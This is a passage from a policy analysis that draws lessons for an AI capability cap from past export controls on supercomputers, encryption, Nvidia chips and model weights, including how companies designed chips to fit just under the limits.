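The unit of measurement caused trouble too. MTOPS included short, simple operations, which overstated some computers' scientific ability by as much as a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). It also failed to separate machines built from cheap mass-market processors from those with vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers and which officials thought more important for national security. The new formula came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinated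 their export controls. In simplified notation it is:

score = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × P

V is the peak speed of a computer's vector processors and P that of its other processors, both in trillions of high-precision calculations per second. The limit was 0.75, so a machine with only non-vector processors needed a licence above 2.5 trillion calculations per second, and one with only vector processors needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion. The bureau called the weight of 0.3 "a rough approximation", but that weight determined which products companies could export freely. The weights in a capability index would similarly determine which AI models exceeded a legal limit.

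The bureau converted some older limits by finding a chip whose old score matched the limit, calculating its score under the new formula and rounding up. It used the Intel 386 for a limit of 6 MTOPS. A testing office could do the same with model X whenever it replaced a benchmark.

By 2023 the limit had risen to 29, and new servers with 32 processors were about to exceed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it to 70. Member countries expected the new limit to leave room for a few years' growth.

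Officials also struggled to track computers after they were sold. In the 1990s a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally received 17 American machines, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. A Commerce official testified in January 2002 that about 700 inspections of exported computers had yet to be done. GAO noted that even when inspectors got in, they could confirm where a computer was but not how its owner used it. Inspectors looking for a forbidden training run in a data centre would have the same difficulty.

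### Encryption: a limit that weakened the product

Encryption software scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of bits. Each extra bit doubles the time an attacker needs to try every possible key. For many years the State Department generally refused to let companies export products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

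In January 1997 an attacker broke a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours. A 56-bit key has 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many possibilities, so the same attack would have taken about 26 years. But within about two years, a group using a network of nearly 100,000 PCs broke a 56-bit key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* traces how the government relaxed the limit in steps. A few countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained excluded throughout.

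| Date | What companies could generally export |
|---|---|
| Before December 1996 | Keys up to 40 bits, with exceptions for banks and some others |
| December 1996 | Up to 56 bits if the company promised to develop key recovery, and any length with key recovery |
| 1998 | Up to 56 bits without that promise |
| January 2000 | Any length to private users, and retail products to governments too, usually after a technical review |
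| October 2000 | The same, with fewer formalities for 23 countries |

Under key recovery, a third party held a spare key that the police could obtain with legal authority. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) made companies submit a plan for developing key-recovery products and renew their permission every six months. Officials were using a technical limit to bargain for these products. Lutnick did much the same in June 2026, when he lifted the controls on Fable 5 in return for promises of cooperation.

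Americans could legally use encryption of any strength in the United States. But most companies didn't want to make two versions of a product, so the export limit also affected what Americans could buy, as the Clinton administration intended. Court rulings that treated encryption code as speech and companies that were losing sales added to the pressure for change. In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed any key length for private users abroad. The Wassenaar members later dropped the key-length limits on mass-market products, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002).

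Encryption is mainly a defensive technology, and a fixed limit on its strength left users less protected each year as attackers' computers improved. A capability cap could similarly put people who defend software at a disadvantage if they had to use models no better than X while criminals used a stronger foreign one. This is an argument for letting vetted defenders use models above a release cap, much as the encryption rules made exceptions for banks.

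### From two letters to a general rule

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, with immediate effect, to send its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia (ITPro, *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*). AMD disclosed a similar restriction on its MI250 chip. Officials used "is informed" letters, as they later did with Anthropic. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) says that the government rarely sent such letters and that the legal basis was the risk that military users in China, Russia and a few other countries would obtain the chips.

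Nvidia's letter also used the A100 as a reference chip. It covered any future Nvidia chip whose peak performance and speed of connection to other chips both reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100", according to Converge Digest's *US blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100*. Nvidia estimated that about $400 million in sales was at risk in one quarter. The letter applied only to Nvidia, so a start-up with an identical chip could still have sold it to China.

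The Commerce Department closed that gap six weeks later, on 7 October 2022, by announcing a regulation that covered every exporter. The regulation set two numerical thresholds, one for processing and one for connection speed, in place of the comparison with the A100.

Officials could move this quickly because a chip's speed is listed on its data sheet. Nvidia and AMD were also the only American companies with much to sell at that level, so few competitors could benefit from the delay. Neither condition held when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. Lutnick's letter set no threshold that officials could copy into a regulation, and OpenAI already had a model nearly as capable as Fable 5. Before extending the restriction to competitors, Commerce would have had to decide which abilities mattered, choose tests and run them on each company's models.

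A legislature could require any order against a single developer to lapse after, say, 60 days unless the regulator had published a general rule. The chip controls would have met that deadline. For models, the regulator could meet it only if it already had the tests ready.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

Under the October 2022 rule, exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16, or 4,992.

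Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were an A100 and an H100 with slower connections.

| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under 2022 rule | Licence for China under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

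In October 2023 Commerce removed the connection test, so any advanced data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also limited performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area, to stop buyers from combining smaller chips to get around the rule. A weaker tier, which required exporters at least to notify the government, began at 2,400 for chips of moderate density. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just over 1% below the 2,400 threshold.

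The H20 was slow at training but not at running finished models. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 can read about 4.0 terabytes per second, and the H100 about 3.35. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* estimates that the H20 runs models 20% faster than the banned H100. Running models has also become an important part of training.

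Nvidia obeyed the law each time and kept the ability in its chips that the limit did not cover. Developers would respond to a compute threshold in the same way. A direct test of capability would be harder to design around, provided the Office tested the abilities it cared about.

### The chip rules by 2026

In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, along with any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of the resulting revenue.

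In December 2025, President Trump went further and said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. A January 2026 Commerce Department rule required officials to review licence applications case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit. Chinese customers generally still could not buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

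The government had changed its policy three times in nine months, so these figures may not last. In May 2026 Anthropic still described the controls on the most capable chips as tight. As with computers in the 1990s, China could buy more capable chips once American companies had better ones.

### A short-lived control on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration applied export controls to AI models themselves. Its AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP to the Commerce Department's control list, as ECCN 4E091. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights to most countries, with exemptions for companies based in the United States and certain allies. They could still have trained the models and sold access to them from their own servers.

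As Reddie notes, the control exempted all published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so each improvement in that model would have released more closed models from the control. If officials had judged power by capability, a leading closed model might have stayed under control for only about four months, the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones that Epoch AI found in 2026. If they had judged it by training compute, the control would probably have lasted longer, because open-weight developers often use less compute.

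These exemptions suit an export control, which is meant to deny foreigners something they cannot get elsewhere. They would be perverse in a release cap, because a developer could have escaped 4E091 by publishing its model's weights, the main thing a release cap is meant to prevent.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the entire rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", as quoted in Harvard Law Review. Commerce also told its staff not to enforce the rule, and Reddie, writing a year later, describes 4E091 as "currently not enforced". Models of that size were only beginning to appear, so there is almost no evidence of how well the control worked.

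### When foreigners already have the product

Foreign availability is a ground for dropping an export control. It applies when buyers can get a comparable product in sufficient quantity from another country, so the control reduces exporters' sales without keeping the product from anyone. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped controlling a group of silicone fluids for this reason, after market research found that countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement could make them.

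Foreign availability was harder to establish for computers. The 1996 relaxation relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already available worldwide and impossible to control. GAO found no empirical evidence for this in the study. GAO itself identified three Japanese competitors, one German and one British, all from countries with similar controls. It concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. In later testimony, GAO added that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The evidence was better by 2006, when Chinese clusters appeared on the public list of the world's fastest computers.

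In a 1996 order on encryption, President Clinton declared that exports might harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad, and that the facts about availability were too secret to discuss in court. The order kept foreign availability out of court, but companies and members of Congress continued to raise it. A survey in 1997 found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted more than 800 from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The government announced its main relaxation of the controls three months later.

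How much foreign availability weakens the case for a capability cap depends on the danger legislators want to prevent. If they fear that customers will misuse a model, a foreign model of equal capability that anyone can download defeats much of the cap's purpose. If they fear that a model will escape its developer's control, a second such model in California adds to the danger even if a Chinese company already has one. A law that took foreign availability into account should also define it, because a foreign model may be free to download, on sale through a company's servers, or known only from a laboratory's announcement.

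### Did the chip controls slow Chinese AI?

Anthropic, a supporter of the controls, calls them incredibly successful. It reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories say a shortage of computing power is a main constraint and blame the controls for it. One executive called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Companies that want those chips have a reason to say this, but the executives are also contradicting Chinese officials and state media, who say the controls are futile.

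Critics object that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that the Chinese government began its main chip programmes years before the controls. Anthropic also says that Chinese manufacturers still lack the most advanced lithography machines and cannot make the fastest kind of memory in large quantities.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years and that the controls had encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia had lost sales, and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so both companies have an interest in how the controls are judged. Huang's market share figures also don't measure how many chips Chinese developers have or how good their models are.

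Critics of chip export controls often cite DeepSeek, which reported training V3 on 2,048 H800 chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly eight weeks. Because the H800 has slower connections between chips, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. But the 2022 rule had permitted the H800, so V3 is good evidence that officials set that limit in the wrong place, but not of what a tighter one would do. Smuggling also makes the effect of the controls harder to judge.

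The delay caused by a shortage of chips can be roughly estimated from the growth in leading models' effective compute, which was about 14-fold a year on the earlier trends. At that rate, the AI Futures Project's estimate that China lags by four to eight months corresponds to a 2.4- to 5.8-fold gap in effective compute. Anthropic cites a study estimating that, with stronger controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If the two sides' training runs differed by the same factor, the lag would be about 11 months. Distillation would shorten the lag, and having less compute for experiments would lengthen it.

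The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by some months and limited how many customers they can serve. They do not explain the whole lag, because Chinese developers were already behind in 2022. A delay of that size is more useful under export controls, which let American companies keep advancing, than under an American training cap, where it would only postpone China catching up.

### Foreign partners and official reasons

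Supercomputer controls were easiest to coordinate when few countries made the machines. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main manufacturers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. But in 1993 the United States unilaterally raised its limit under the agreement to 2,000 MTOPS, and Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500. The Wassenaar Arrangement has many more members but is voluntary, and one member may sell what another has refused to sell. An international capability cap would be easier to agree on while only two countries had developers near the limit.

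Congress also tried to slow the rise of the computer limits. A 1997 law required the President to report to Congress on foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security before raising the limits for countries such as China. The President originally had to give six months' notice, and later 60 days. GAO repeatedly found the reports incomplete, most recently in 2006, but officials raised the limits anyway. A legislature that wanted to keep a reference model in place would have to give someone the power to reject a badly justified change.
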